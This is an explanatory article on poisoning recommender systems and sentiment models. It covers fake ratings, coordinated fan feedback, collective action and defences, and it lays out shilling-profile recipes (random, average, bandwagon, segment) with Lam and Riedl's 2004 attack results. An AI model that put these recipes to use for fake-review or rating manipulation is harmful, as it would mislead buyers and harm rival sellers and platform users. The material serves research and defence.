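# Data poisoning of recommender systems and sentiment models: fake ratings, coordinated feedback and defences

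## How ratings and reviews become predictions

A recommender system is software that selects items a particular person will probably like, such as films, products, songs or posts, from a catalogue too large to browse. A sentiment model labels text as positive, negative or neutral, or scores how positive it is. Companies use sentiment models to track what reviewers and social media users think of a product. Both systems learn from data that the public supplies, and on most platforms anyone with an account can add false ratings, clicks or reviews. Data poisoning means adding to or altering a model's training data to change what the model learns. A seller might do this to get a product recommended more often, or a competitor's product less often.

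The concern goes back to the early years of online shopping. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes eBay members who bought good ratings from other members, and Sony Pictures, which admitted in 2001 that it had promoted its films with quotes from invented critics.

### The rating table

Most recommenders start with a table with one row per user and one column per item. Each cell records what the user did with that item, and a user's row is their profile. Most cells are empty because most users rate only a small fraction of the catalogue. MovieLens 1M, a standard research collection of film ratings, has 1 million ratings from 6,040 users on 3,952 films, according to *N²* (2025), a paper on software for filling in such tables. About 4% of the cells are therefore filled.

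Collaborative filtering predicts what a user will like from the ratings or behaviour of other users, in effect filling in the empty cells of a table of users and items. It needs no description of the items, so the same method works in any domain, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) counts among the method's main attractions. The lack of item descriptions also leaves it exposed to fake ratings, because if a system has no information about a film except how accounts rated it, only genuine ratings can offset the fake ones.

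Ratings such as stars or a thumbs-up are explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is behaviour treated as a sign of preference, such as clicks, views, plays and purchases. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone and described how the two kinds of feedback differ. Viewing records can't express dislike as a star rating can, because someone who never watched a show may not have heard of it. They are also noisy, since the viewer may have been asleep. A higher star rating means the viewer liked the show more, while more viewings only make the system more confident that the viewer likes it at all.

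Their solution splits each cell in two. The preference is 1 if the user watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the number of times user $u$ watched show $i$, and $\alpha$ is a constant for which 40 worked well. One complete viewing then weighs 41 times as much as an empty cell, and ten viewings weigh 401 times as much. A single account can therefore gain weight by repetition, which star ratings seldom allow, since a site normally keeps one rating per account and item.

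### Nearest neighbours

The oldest prediction rule in common use looks for people with similar taste. To predict how user $u$ will rate item $i$, the user-user method finds the $k$ users most similar to $u$ who have rated $i$, and takes a weighted average of their opinions:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating, $r_{v,i} - \bar r_v$ is how far neighbour $v$ rated the item above or below $v$'s average, and $w_{u,v}$ is the similarity of the two users, usually the correlation between their ratings. Lam and Riedl used 20 neighbours and ignored negative correlations.

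Suppose a user's average rating is 3.5 stars. One neighbour, with similarity 0.8, rated a film one star above their own average, and another, with similarity 0.4, rated it half a star below. The weighted average of these differences is (0.8 − 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.5, so the predicted rating is 4.0. If a fake account copies enough ordinary opinions to reach a similarity of 0.8, and rates the film 1.5 stars above its own average, the prediction rises to 4.4. The fake account affects the prediction only if the system selects it as a neighbour, so it needs plausible ratings of other items as well as its rating of the attacker's target.

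The item-item method turns the table on its side. It predicts from the same user's ratings of similar items:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \frac{\sum_j s_{i,j}\, r_{u,j}}{\sum_j |s_{i,j}|}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$, computed from how all users rated the two. Someone who gave 5 and 3 stars to two films, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to a third, gets a prediction of 4.5 for the third. The ratings $r_{u,j}$ in this formula belong to the person who receives the prediction, so a fake account can act only through the similarities.

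### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation compresses the table. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, typically between 20 and 100 of them, which Koren and colleagues call factors. A factor may correspond to something recognisable, such as how serious a film is, or to nothing that anyone can name. The item's list $q_i$ records how much of each factor the item has, and the user's list $p_u$ records how much the user cares for it. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the match between them. The full prediction adds this match to three simpler terms:

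$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_i + b_u + q_i^{T} p_u$$

A baseline estimate of a rating adds three terms. The first is the average of all ratings, $\mu$. The second is the item bias $b_i$, the amount by which people rate this item above or below that average. The third is the user bias $b_u$, which measures how generous or harsh this user's ratings are compared with the average. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 below average. The estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is therefore 3.9 stars, before accounting for how well the film matches his tastes.

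Training finds the numbers that fit the known ratings best. It minimises

$$\sum_{(u,i)} (r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2 + \lambda\left(\|p_u\|^2 + \|q_i\|^2 + b_u^2 + b_i^2\right)$$

over all the filled cells. The part multiplied by $\lambda$ penalises large values, so that the model does not fit the accidents of a sparse table. A common procedure goes through the ratings one at a time, computes the error $e_{ui}$ between the true and the predicted rating, and nudges the item's factors accordingly, with $\gamma$ setting the size of the step:

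$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma\,(e_{ui}\, p_u - \lambda q_i)$$

A false rating adds one more term to the sum. If a fake account gives five stars where the model predicted three, the error is positive, and the step moves the item's factors towards those of the fake account and of any real users with similar factors. The rating also raises the item bias, which is part of every user's prediction for that item. Koren and colleagues mention adversarial users who try to tilt ratings, and note that the sum can include a confidence weight for each rating, so that suspect ratings count for less. This requires identifying the suspect ratings, which is hard.

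These older methods are still in use. In a reproduction study, *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), matrix factorisation remained the strongest baseline for rating accuracy. Large platforms run several models in sequence, usually for retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking (*TGR*, 2026). *PI2I* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses item-item similarity, computed from clicks, to cut billions of products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao to a shortlist, which a neural network then scores. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker that is built on a large language model and reads a member's history as text. It outperformed the existing production ranker in a large live test. It is still trained on what members played, how long they watched, what they abandoned and their thumb ratings, so false behaviour could still enter its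 training data.

### Sentiment models

A sentiment model learns from texts labelled with their sentiment. Labelling reviews by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often use the reviewer's star rating as the label, which means the reviewer supplies both the text and its label. Typically, four and five stars count as positive and one and two as negative, while three-star reviews are either treated as neutral or left out.

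The simplest such classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

where $x_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs, $w_j$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities agree with the labels as closely as possible. If "refund" turns up mostly in one-star reviews, its weight becomes negative. If enough five-star reviews contain the word, the weight rises. Neural networks replace the word count with a representation of the whole passage, but they learn from the same pairs of text and label. Developers can also put general-purpose language models to this work, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe in passing.

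An analyst usually runs a sentiment model over thousands of texts and combines the outputs into one score for a product, company or topic, such as the share of positive texts minus the share of negative ones. With 550 positive, 150 neutral and 300 negative posts, the score is +0.25. If someone adds 100 false complaints, it falls to about +0.14, even though the model is unchanged and labels every post correctly. False texts can therefore distort the score either by training the model to mislabel texts or by adding to the texts that an accurate model labels.

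### What the attacker wants, knows and can afford

The NIST taxonomy separates attacks by when they happen. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. Adding mislabelled reviews to a sentiment model's training set, for example, can affect how it classifies other people's texts. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model, such as by rewording a complaint so that the model classifies it as praise. This affects only that text. A backdoor is a learned rule triggered by a chosen word or pattern, so the attacker must act both during and after training. The distinction between poisoning and evasion is less clear for recommenders. A nearest-neighbour system has no trained model separate from its table of ratings, so new ratings take effect as soon as the system recomputes its similarities.

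A threat model describes the attacker's goals and available means. Most research concerns promotion and demotion attacks, which aim to get a target item recommended more often or less often. An attacker may also want to cause general damage by making recommendations so poor that users leave. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), sellers typically carry out promotion and demotion attacks, and the platform's competitors often seek general damage.

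Attacks labelled "black-box" can assume different amounts of knowledge. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see. Grey-box attacks lie in between, and one common form assumes the attacker has data that resembles the training data. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its attack black-box because the attacker does not know the algorithm, but it assumes the attacker has enough of the platform's data to train a surrogate model as a stand-in for the real one. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) makes a similar assumption. Under NIST's definitions, both attacks would be closer to grey-box. The assumption is plausible because companies such as Amazon have released large sets of reviews for research,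 but these results do not show what a complete outsider without such data could do.

An attacker's budget is mainly the number of fake accounts, which papers usually give as a share of the user base. On a platform with a million users, 1% is 10,000 accounts and 0.05% is 500. Mao and colleagues allow their attacker at most 0.1%, but note that even a small number of accounts carries a registration cost and a risk from bot detection. The number of items each account rates also counts towards the budget and affects whether the attack goes unnoticed. Lam and Riedl had their fake accounts rate every film in the system, and they acknowledge that an operator could easily identify the accounts from this alone.

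### Measuring an attack and a defence

Prediction shift is the average change that an attack causes in the predicted ratings of the target items. Lam and Riedl count movement in the attacker's direction as positive, so a successful demotion also has a positive shift. A weakness of the measure is that it gives a rise from 2 to 3 stars the same weight as a rise from 4 to 5, although the first rarely gets a film recommended and the second may well do so.

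Hit ratio deals with this by counting what users see:

$$\text{HR@}K = \frac{\text{real users with the target item in their top } K}{\text{real users evaluated}}$$

$K$ should depend on how far people scroll. Lam and Riedl checked 137,991 recommendation searches on the MovieLens site, and the median search ended within the first 40 films. Many later papers set $K$ to 10 or 20.

The usual measure of an attack on a sentiment model is the attack success rate, the share of test texts to which the poisoned model assigns the attacker's chosen label. In a backdoor test, these test texts contain the trigger and have a correct label other than the one the attacker chose.

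Precision and recall measure how well a detector finds fake accounts. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, and recall is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags. Suppose a site has 100 fake accounts, and a detector flags 150 accounts, including 90 of the fakes. Its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 60%, because the other 60 flagged accounts belong to real customers.

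Mean absolute error (MAE) measures a recommender's ordinary accuracy as the average distance between predicted and actual ratings over a test set, whether the predictions are too high or too low. An operator who tracks MAE could still miss an attack that targets only a few items. In Lam and Riedl's strongest promotion attack on the user-user method, 100 fake accounts joined a table of 7,463 users, and the predicted ratings of 22 target films rose by 1.30 stars on average, while MAE rose by only 0.019. The 22 films had about 10,000 of the table's 1 million ratings, so an extra error of one star on each of those ratings would add only about 0.01 to the overall average. Similarly, a backdoored sentiment model can keep its usual accuracy on ordinary reviews because few of them contain the trigger.

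Lam and Riedl judged their evidence insufficient to settle whether accuracy figures are useful for spotting attacks. Some of the changes they recorded were as large as improvements that researchers report as significant. The operator of a live site cannot simply switch to prediction shift or hit ratio, because both require knowing which items the attacker chose, and only researchers who stage an attack themselves have that list.

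## Strategic users and malicious attackers

Some people feed a recommender misleading data without meaning to attack it. A listener may give a thumbs-up to a song they dislike because they want to hear more of that genre. A seller who pays for a hundred five-star reviews, by contrast, is attacking the system. Both change what the system learns, but they call for different responses.

Strategic manipulation means changing one's own behaviour to get a better result from a system, usually through a real account. Malicious manipulation means supplying false data to mislead the system in a way that harms other people. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what the person wants, whether the account is real, whether the feedback is truthful, and who is harmed. In practice, the same case often looks strategic by some of these criteria and malicious by others.

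| Case | What the person wants | Account | Signal | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener who tunes a feed | Better recommendations | Real | Sometimes false | Mostly the listener |
| Vendor who buys reviews | Sales | Real or fake | False or paid for | Buyers and rival vendors |
| Fans who coordinate | Success for a performer | Mostly real | Sincere support, inflated activity | Other users and performers |
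| Customers who protest by mass reviewing | A change of company policy | Real | Real anger, not always about the product | The company and readers of the reviews |
| Residents who divert tourists | Shorter queues | Probably real | False | Tourists |

A vendor that manipulates its reviews seems the clearest case of malice, but some vendors pay real customers to write them, so a search for fake accounts can miss the manipulation.

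Fans are harder to classify as strategic users or malicious attackers. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observed 43 organisers from 12 fan clubs in China over two years. The organisers learn by trial and error which likes, comments and plays make a performer more visible, then publish tutorials for ordinary fans, who can number in the millions. This is feedback flooding, in which many accounts coordinate to send the same signal so that it outweighs ordinary feedback. The fans do like the performer, but some of their activity doesn't reflect real listening, as when they leave a song playing on mute. Weibo, a Chinese social network, created a separate trending list for entertainment in December 2020 to stop fan campaigns from crowding out news. Melon, South Korea's leading music streaming service, stopped counting muted plays in 2023. The study is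 better evidence of how fans organise than of how much they change rankings, since the organisers often judged success by their own impressions.

Whether the ratings in a mass-review protest are truthful depends on what they are taken to measure. If thousands of people who own a game give it one star because the publisher has raised the subscription price, their anger is real, but a reader who takes the stars as a measure of the game itself will be misled. People can also protest with votes. Xiao and colleagues mention activists who in 2018 organized mass upvoting on the discussion site Reddit, which led Google to associate the word "idiot" with pictures of Donald Trump. Groups can also file large numbers of complaints about a post to get it removed.

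In the tourism case, users posted misleading praise for a sympathetic reason. According to CCM's *Fake Reviews to Fool AI* (2024), Londoners on Reddit complained that influencers had made the Black Pig, a favourite place to eat in Borough Market, too popular. One reported finding over 200 people in the queue. They responded by flooding Google with praise for the Angus Steakhouse, which locals like less, hoping that AI systems would send tourists there instead. The article does not measure whether any recommendation changed.

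Many people would sympathise with the Londoners, but their reviews were malicious by the definition above because they were false and would harm tourists. Fans who play a song they enjoy are acting strategically at most, but they come closer to malice when they leave it playing on mute overnight to inflate its chart position. The label therefore fits particular acts better than it fits people or groups.

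### How many users act strategically

Recommenders usually treat a like as a reaction to the item alone. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether it is also an attempt to steer the algorithm. In their model, the system shows an item $Z_t$ at each step $t$, and the user responds with a behaviour $B_t$ and receives a payoff $U(Z_t, B_t)$. A naive user picks the response with the highest immediate payoff. A strategic user picks a policy $\pi$, a rule for responding to items, that maximises the expected total over all $T$ steps:

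$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right]$$

Each response affects later recommendations, so a strategic user may skip an enjoyable cat video to avoid a feed full of cats. A strategic user's behaviour, unlike a naive user's, should depend on what they believe the algorithm tracks and on whether they expect further recommendations.

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Participants used a purpose-built music player for two five-minute sessions. At the start, the researchers told half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another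 that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no information. The songs were in fact chosen at random, so the music could not explain any differences between the groups.

Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered gave 2.9 more of them than the group given no information, while those told that listening time mattered gave 3.0 fewer. The two groups averaged 11.7 and 6.4 likes and dislikes, respectively. Participants who were promised recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who were not, made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and clicked other controls, such as pause, 6.9 more times.

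Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that likes fell even though the instructions about listening time never mentioned them, and that clicks on the other controls rose even though no instructions mentioned those controls. If people use likes to shape future recommendations, as they argue, information about the algorithm should matter more to those who expect recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. Some participants may have followed the hint out of habit.

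In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described steering algorithms in ordinary life, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate runs, and the 47% figure had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One participant had "liked" a Blink-182 song they hated to hear similar bands. Several kept more than one account so that one interest would not affect recommendations for another. These accounts are Sybil identities, meaning that one party controls several of them, but they do no obvious harm.

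A year earlier, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), three researchers at Google, had written in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all, is likely to be relatively limited". The disagreement is partly about definitions, because they reserve "strategic" for actions that anticipate how others will react. If a listener picks a track they dislike to get more by the same artist, Boutilier and colleagues would call this planning, as long as the listener takes the system's rules as fixed or believes that the system serves their interests. Cen and colleagues would call it strategic. But Boutilier and colleagues also predict that users will rarely think through how the whole system responds, and that those who manipulate it will often do so to help a favourite artist or seller. They expect more strategic behaviour from creators and vendors.

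The experiment is evidence that many people tune their own feeds, but it did not test attempts to change other people's. In May 2025, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 American users, 32 of whom said they had at least once interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. The sample was small, and people who have done this once may not do it often, so these attempts could make up a tiny share of all clicks.

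### Algorithmic collective action

One person who boosts a song has little effect. In algorithmic collective action, a group of users coordinates changes to the data they control to change what a system learns. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulates fans who each add one new song to a playlist they own. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner took a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, which learns from the order of songs in playlists to suggest what should come next, and trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists. They assigned a random share of the playlists, $\alpha$, to the collective.

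Success, $S(\alpha)$, is the share of test playlists for which the new song appears among the top $K$ recommendations, which makes it a form of hit ratio. Amplification compares the gain in success with the size of the collective:

$$\text{Amp}(\alpha) = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(0)}{\alpha}$$

If 1% of the training playlists contain the song and the system recommends it for 5% of test playlists, the amplification is 5. A value of 1 means the song is as common in the recommendations as in the training data.

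Position matters because only the top $K$ songs get any exposure. A song that ranks just below the cut-off for every playlist gains nothing, so the collective does better to concentrate its effort. The researchers tested two ways of doing this. InClust places the new song directly before a song that is common in the collective's playlists, so many members reinforce the same association between the new song and the kind of music that leads up to the popular one. DirLoF places the new song directly after the rarest song in each playlist. Nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once, so a single insertion may be the strongest available evidence of what should follow such a track.

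With 0.02% of the playlists, or about 200, DirLoF reached an average amplification of 22.8, while inserting the song at random positions achieved nothing. DirLoF peaked at about 25 with 0.025% of the playlists. With 0.2%, DirLoF reached 10.7 and random insertion reached 4.3. InClust began to work at about 0.1% and reached an amplification of 10 at 2%.

A small collective can achieve high amplification and still get few recommendations. If it controls 0.025% of the playlists, an amplification of 25 gets the song recommended for about 0.6% of playlists, whereas a collective with 2% needs an amplification of only 10 to reach 20%. The DirLoF results also assume that the collective knows how often each song occurs in the training data. With public play counts instead, a collective with 1% of the playlists kept over 85% of the amplification, and one with 0.1% kept about half. These shares are similar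 to the budgets in research on attacks, such as Mao and colleagues' limit of 0.1% fake accounts.

Each recommendation that the new song gains displaces another song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that songs at all levels of popularity lost recommendations, with no sign that any one artist suffered disproportionately. Even when a collective controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the new song displaced one that suited the playlist in less than 15% of cases. The harm to others is therefore small, but it could add up if hundreds of fan groups did the same. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extends the theory to several groups acting at once.

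### Boosting content for other people

Some users act on behalf of strangers. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) cites research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared posts partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups in other people's feeds. Fedorova and colleagues worked out conditions under which such campaigns succeed.

In this model, the recommender cannot learn every detail of the table of users and items, so it keeps only the patterns of taste whose strength exceeds a cut-off, $\tau$. A singular value measures each pattern's strength, which grows with the number of people who share the taste and with how highly they rate the items. Suppose a majority and a minority like entirely different items, and $\tau$ lies above the strength of all the minority's patterns and below that of all the majority's. Then every majority user gets their favourite item, and every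 minority user gets a popular item they do not want.

Now suppose that $C$ majority users give a rating of $\eta$ to a niche item that does not interest them, to help minority users who like only that item. The plan works, and leaves no one with worse recommendations, if $\eta$ is lower than the rating that each majority user gives their own favourite and

$$\tau^2 < \min\{\sigma^2,\ \eta^2 C + s\} - \eta\sqrt{n}\,A$$

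Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the weakest majority pattern, $s$ is the sum of squares of the niche item's genuine ratings, and $n$ is the number of popular items. $A$ is the largest total rating that the collective's members give to any one popular item. $A$ is large when the members share a favourite. In that case, the niche item's ratings resemble the favourite's and add less new information.

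For example, suppose 25 popular items each have 100 fans who rate them 1, and a niche item has 4 fans who rate it 1. The pattern for each popular item has a strength of √100 = 10, and the pattern for the niche item has a strength of √4 = 2, so a cut-off of 5 removes the niche item. If two fans of each popular item form a collective of 50 and rate the niche item 0.8, then $\eta = 0.8$, $C = 50$ and $s = 4$, so $\eta^2 C + s$ is 32 + 4 = 36. The term to subtract is 0.8 × 5 × 2 = 8. The result, 28, is greater than 5² = 25, so the 4 fans now get the item they want.

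The platform may also gain. If it values accurate recommendations, it benefits because its users do. If it values engagement, it benefits from the extra activity, though this follows directly from defining engagement as the sum of all ratings.

Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea under looser assumptions. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, using the histories of 85,238 members of Goodreads, a book-review site. They then altered the histories of 80% of the readers of the most popular books to show interest in one of ten little-recommended books and in other work by those ten authors. Among test readers who really had chosen one of the ten books, the rate at which the model recommended it rose from 10% to 100% for one author's book and from 58% to 96% for another's. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

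A collective of 80% is far larger than any likely campaign, and the test included only 10 to 26 such readers for each author. The rates also exclude readers who would not want the books, so they do not measure how often the model recommends the books to those readers.

### What the distinction changes for a defender

A defender can predict a self-interested user. Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who can change their own data, at a cost, to get a favourable outcome. In the standard model, a person with features $x$ presents the features $x'$ that maximise

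$$f(x') - c(x, x')$$

where $f$ is the benefit of the decision and $c$ is the cost of the change. If a loan is worth 10 units to an applicant and each extra point on a credit score costs 1 unit, no one will pay for more than 10 points. The lender can anticipate this and raise the threshold by 10. The drawback is that applicants who deserved the loan all along may now have to pay for extra points too.

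Users often want a recommender to judge their tastes correctly, which makes honesty easier to encourage. A listener who can ask directly for more punk has less reason to press "like" on a song they hate. When a site combines many people's ratings into one score, it can use a strategyproof rule, under which no one gains by misreporting. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out making honesty everyone's best choice except in fairly simple settings, and that recommenders often cannot use payments to reward truthfulness. They add that it can be hard for users to work out how to gain by misreporting, and that the effects of doing so are often limited.

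Incentives for honesty do not deter someone who wants to cause damage. A competitor who hopes that users will leave a platform gains from bad recommendations, so the promise of good ones will not make that competitor rate honestly. The defender then needs a worst-case bound on the harm that any false data can do within a stated budget, such as 100 accounts. One algorithm that provides such a bound is the Influence Limiter, which restricts an account's effect on predictions until its ratings have proved useful.

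*Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) cites evidence that classifiers trained to resist worst-case adversarial inputs lose accuracy on ordinary ones. As a middle course, it proposes preparing for the worst among a set of opponents with plausible incentives, instead of for every conceivable attack.

A vendor who buys fake reviews shows why malice and self-interest need separate treatment. The vendor is malicious but wants a profit, and will stop once the reviews cost more than they earn in extra sales. Raising the price of fake reviews can therefore deter the vendor completely, but an attacker willing to lose money will just buy fewer.

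### When the data look the same

Training data records what accounts did, but not why. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) gives an example without manipulation by users. In a large field experiment, a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Users changed their behaviour in response, the recommender learned from the change, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

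One objection is that distinguishing users by motive is useless for defence. Suppose 200 fans each add a song to one playlist, or one promoter adds it to 200 playlists under false names. If the playlists contain the same songs in both cases, the trained model is the same. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that an individual with many playlists could use their method for private gain, and popular artists could use it to become more dominant.

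The objection holds for any defence that relies only on the training data. It is weaker for a platform that also has sign-up records, payments and device information, which may reveal that one party controls all 200 accounts. This matters because 200 independent fans suggest that other people with similar tastes will like the song, while a promoter's 200 accounts reflect only one person's interest. These records are less useful when the accounts belong to real fans or paid customers. Melon's rule on muted plays avoided this difficulty by excluding a type of behaviour, regardless of who did it or why.

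A worst-case bound also works without knowledge of motives, but it applies to genuine minorities as well as fake ones. In the niche-item example, a rule that prevented any 50 accounts from changing other people's recommendations would stop a promoter with 50 fake accounts. It would also stop the 50 volunteers, and the item's 4 fans would keep getting popular items they do not want.

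## Fake profiles built from simple rules

An attacker with 50 or 100 accounts has to decide which items each account will rate and what ratings to give. In the earliest attacks that researchers studied, the attacker uses a simple rule to decide. The attacker needs to know only a few average ratings or the names of some popular items, and doesn't need a copy of the recommender.

### The parts of a fake profile

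A fake profile divides the catalogue into four parts. The target item receives the highest possible rating in a promotion attack and the lowest in a demotion attack. The attacker picks selected items, such as best-sellers, for a particular effect. Filler items, usually a random sample, make the account resemble an ordinary user's. The account leaves all other items unrated.

*Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems*, by Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, uses "filler size" to mean the share of the catalogue that a profile rates. In a catalogue of 1,682 films, a filler size of 5% means about 84 ratings. A larger filler size gives the profile more items in common with real users, but it takes more work and makes the account more conspicuous.

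Four rules for promotion attacks recur throughout the literature:

| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know | Recommender it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random ratings around the average of all ratings | The overall average and spread | User-user, but weak |
| Average | None | Random ratings around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item | User-user |
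| Bandwagon | Very popular items, with the highest rating | As in the random attack | Which items are popular | User-user |
| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, with the highest rating | The lowest rating | Which items the group likes | Item-item, and also user-user |

The average attack requires knowing each item's average rating, which many sites display. In 2005, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues reported in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* that the attack could work just as well against user-user filtering when each profile rated only a small part of the catalogue. In a random attack, each profile usually has to rate almost every item.

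The bandwagon attack relies on a few products attracting most of the ratings. A fake profile that rates the current best-sellers will have something in common with nearly every user, and best-seller lists are easy to find. The segment attack targets likely customers. Someone promoting a new children's fantasy book would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books, so the fake accounts give top ratings to both the new book and the Harry Potter series.

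Researchers also test attacks that need unrealistic amounts of knowledge to find out how much damage is possible. An attacker might copy whole profiles of real users and add the target item, or build profiles from one person's favourite items. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) lists two simple rules for demoting an item. A love/hate profile gives the target the lowest rating and its filler items the highest. A reverse bandwagon profile gives low ratings to the target and to well-known items that most people dislike.

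### How fake neighbours move a prediction

User-user filtering adjusts a user's average rating according to the neighbours' opinions of the item. Suppose a user's average is 3.5 and every neighbour has a similarity of 0.5. Four real neighbours each rate an item 1 point below their averages, so the prediction is

$$3.5 + \frac{4 \times 0.5 \times (-1)}{4 \times 0.5} = 2.5$$

Two fake neighbours then rate the item 1.5 points above their averages:

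$$3.5 + \frac{4 \times 0.5 \times (-1) + 2 \times 0.5 \times 1.5}{6 \times 0.5} \approx 3.33$$

The real neighbours outnumber the fake ones two to one, but the prediction still rises by 0.83. If no real neighbour had rated the item, the fake accounts alone would have set the prediction at 5.0.

The filler ratings set the fake account's average, which determines how far above that average a five-star rating can be. An account with an average of 3.5 can rate the target 1.5 points above it. If the account gave five stars to so many items that its average was 4.5, the margin would be only 0.5, and the prediction in the example would reach only 3.0.

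Filler ratings also determine whether the account becomes a neighbour. Most people prefer widely admired films to widely disliked ones, so a profile built from each film's average rating will correlate with most users' ratings. Random ratings correlate with a user's tastes only by chance, but that can be enough when there are many fake accounts. If two profiles share 50 rated films, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so roughly a quarter of random profiles would exceed 0.1, the minimum similarity that Lam and Riedl required of a neighbour.

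Recommenders often reduce the similarity score of two users who have rated few of the same items. Lam and Riedl's version counts the similarity in full only if two users have rated at least 50 of the same films, which is why their fake accounts rated every film.

### The 2004 experiments

Lam and Riedl used 999,799 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They chose 22 target films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and ran 24 experiments. The experiments covered user-user and item-item filtering, random and average attacks, promotion and demotion, and 25, 50 or 100 fake accounts. Each fake account gave all 22 target films the highest or the lowest rating.

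Counting accounts understates the size of these attacks. The largest attack increased the number of accounts by only 1.3%, but 100 accounts that each rate 3,404 films add about 340,000 ratings, a quarter of all the ratings in the enlarged table.

The table shows the results for 100 fake accounts. A positive shift is one in the direction the attacker wanted. Before the attacks, a user's top 40 contained an average of 0.57 target films under user-user filtering and 0.24 under item-item filtering.

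| Recommender | Attack | Prediction shift | Change in top-40 appearances | Change in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | Random promotion | 0.830 | +1,649% | +0.009 |
| User-user | Average promotion | 1.300 | +1,918% | +0.019 |
| User-user | Random demotion | 0.759 | −32% | +0.010 |
| User-user | Average demotion | 0.956 | −75% | +0.023 |
| Item-item | Random promotion | 0.069 | +229% | +0.004 |
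| Item-item | Average promotion | 0.471 | +117% | +0.010 |
| Item-item | Random demotion | −0.092 | +333% | +0.004 |
| Item-item | Average demotion | 0.361 | −71% | +0.014 |

Under user-user filtering, the average promotion attack raised the number of target films in a typical top 40 from 0.57 to about 11.5 and pushed 48% of the predictions for target films to five stars. Just 25 fake accounts produced much of this effect, shifting predictions by 1.03 and increasing appearances by 1,286%. Results differed only slightly when Lam and Riedl repeated some experiments with a neighbourhood of 500 users instead of 20, even though fake accounts could fill the smaller one more easily. The larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to attack.

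Item-item filtering was much more resistant. Its prediction is a weighted average of the user's own ratings, so it cannot exceed the user's highest rating of a similar film. Almost no predictions for target films reached five stars. Even after the most successful promotion attack, the top 40 contained fewer than one target film on average.

One demotion attack backfired when 100 random profiles gave the target films one star. Item-item filtering predicted slightly higher ratings for the films, and the average number of them in a top 40 rose from 0.24 to about 1. Lam and Riedl were unsure why, though in small examples they found that lowering an item for some users could raise it for others. The fake accounts may have made the 22 target films resemble one another by giving them all the same extreme rating. A user who liked one target film would then get high predictions for the rest, whether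 the fake ratings were one star or five. This would also explain why demotion increased appearances more than promotion did, since one star is further than five stars from the fake accounts' average of 3.6 (2.6 points compared with 1.4).

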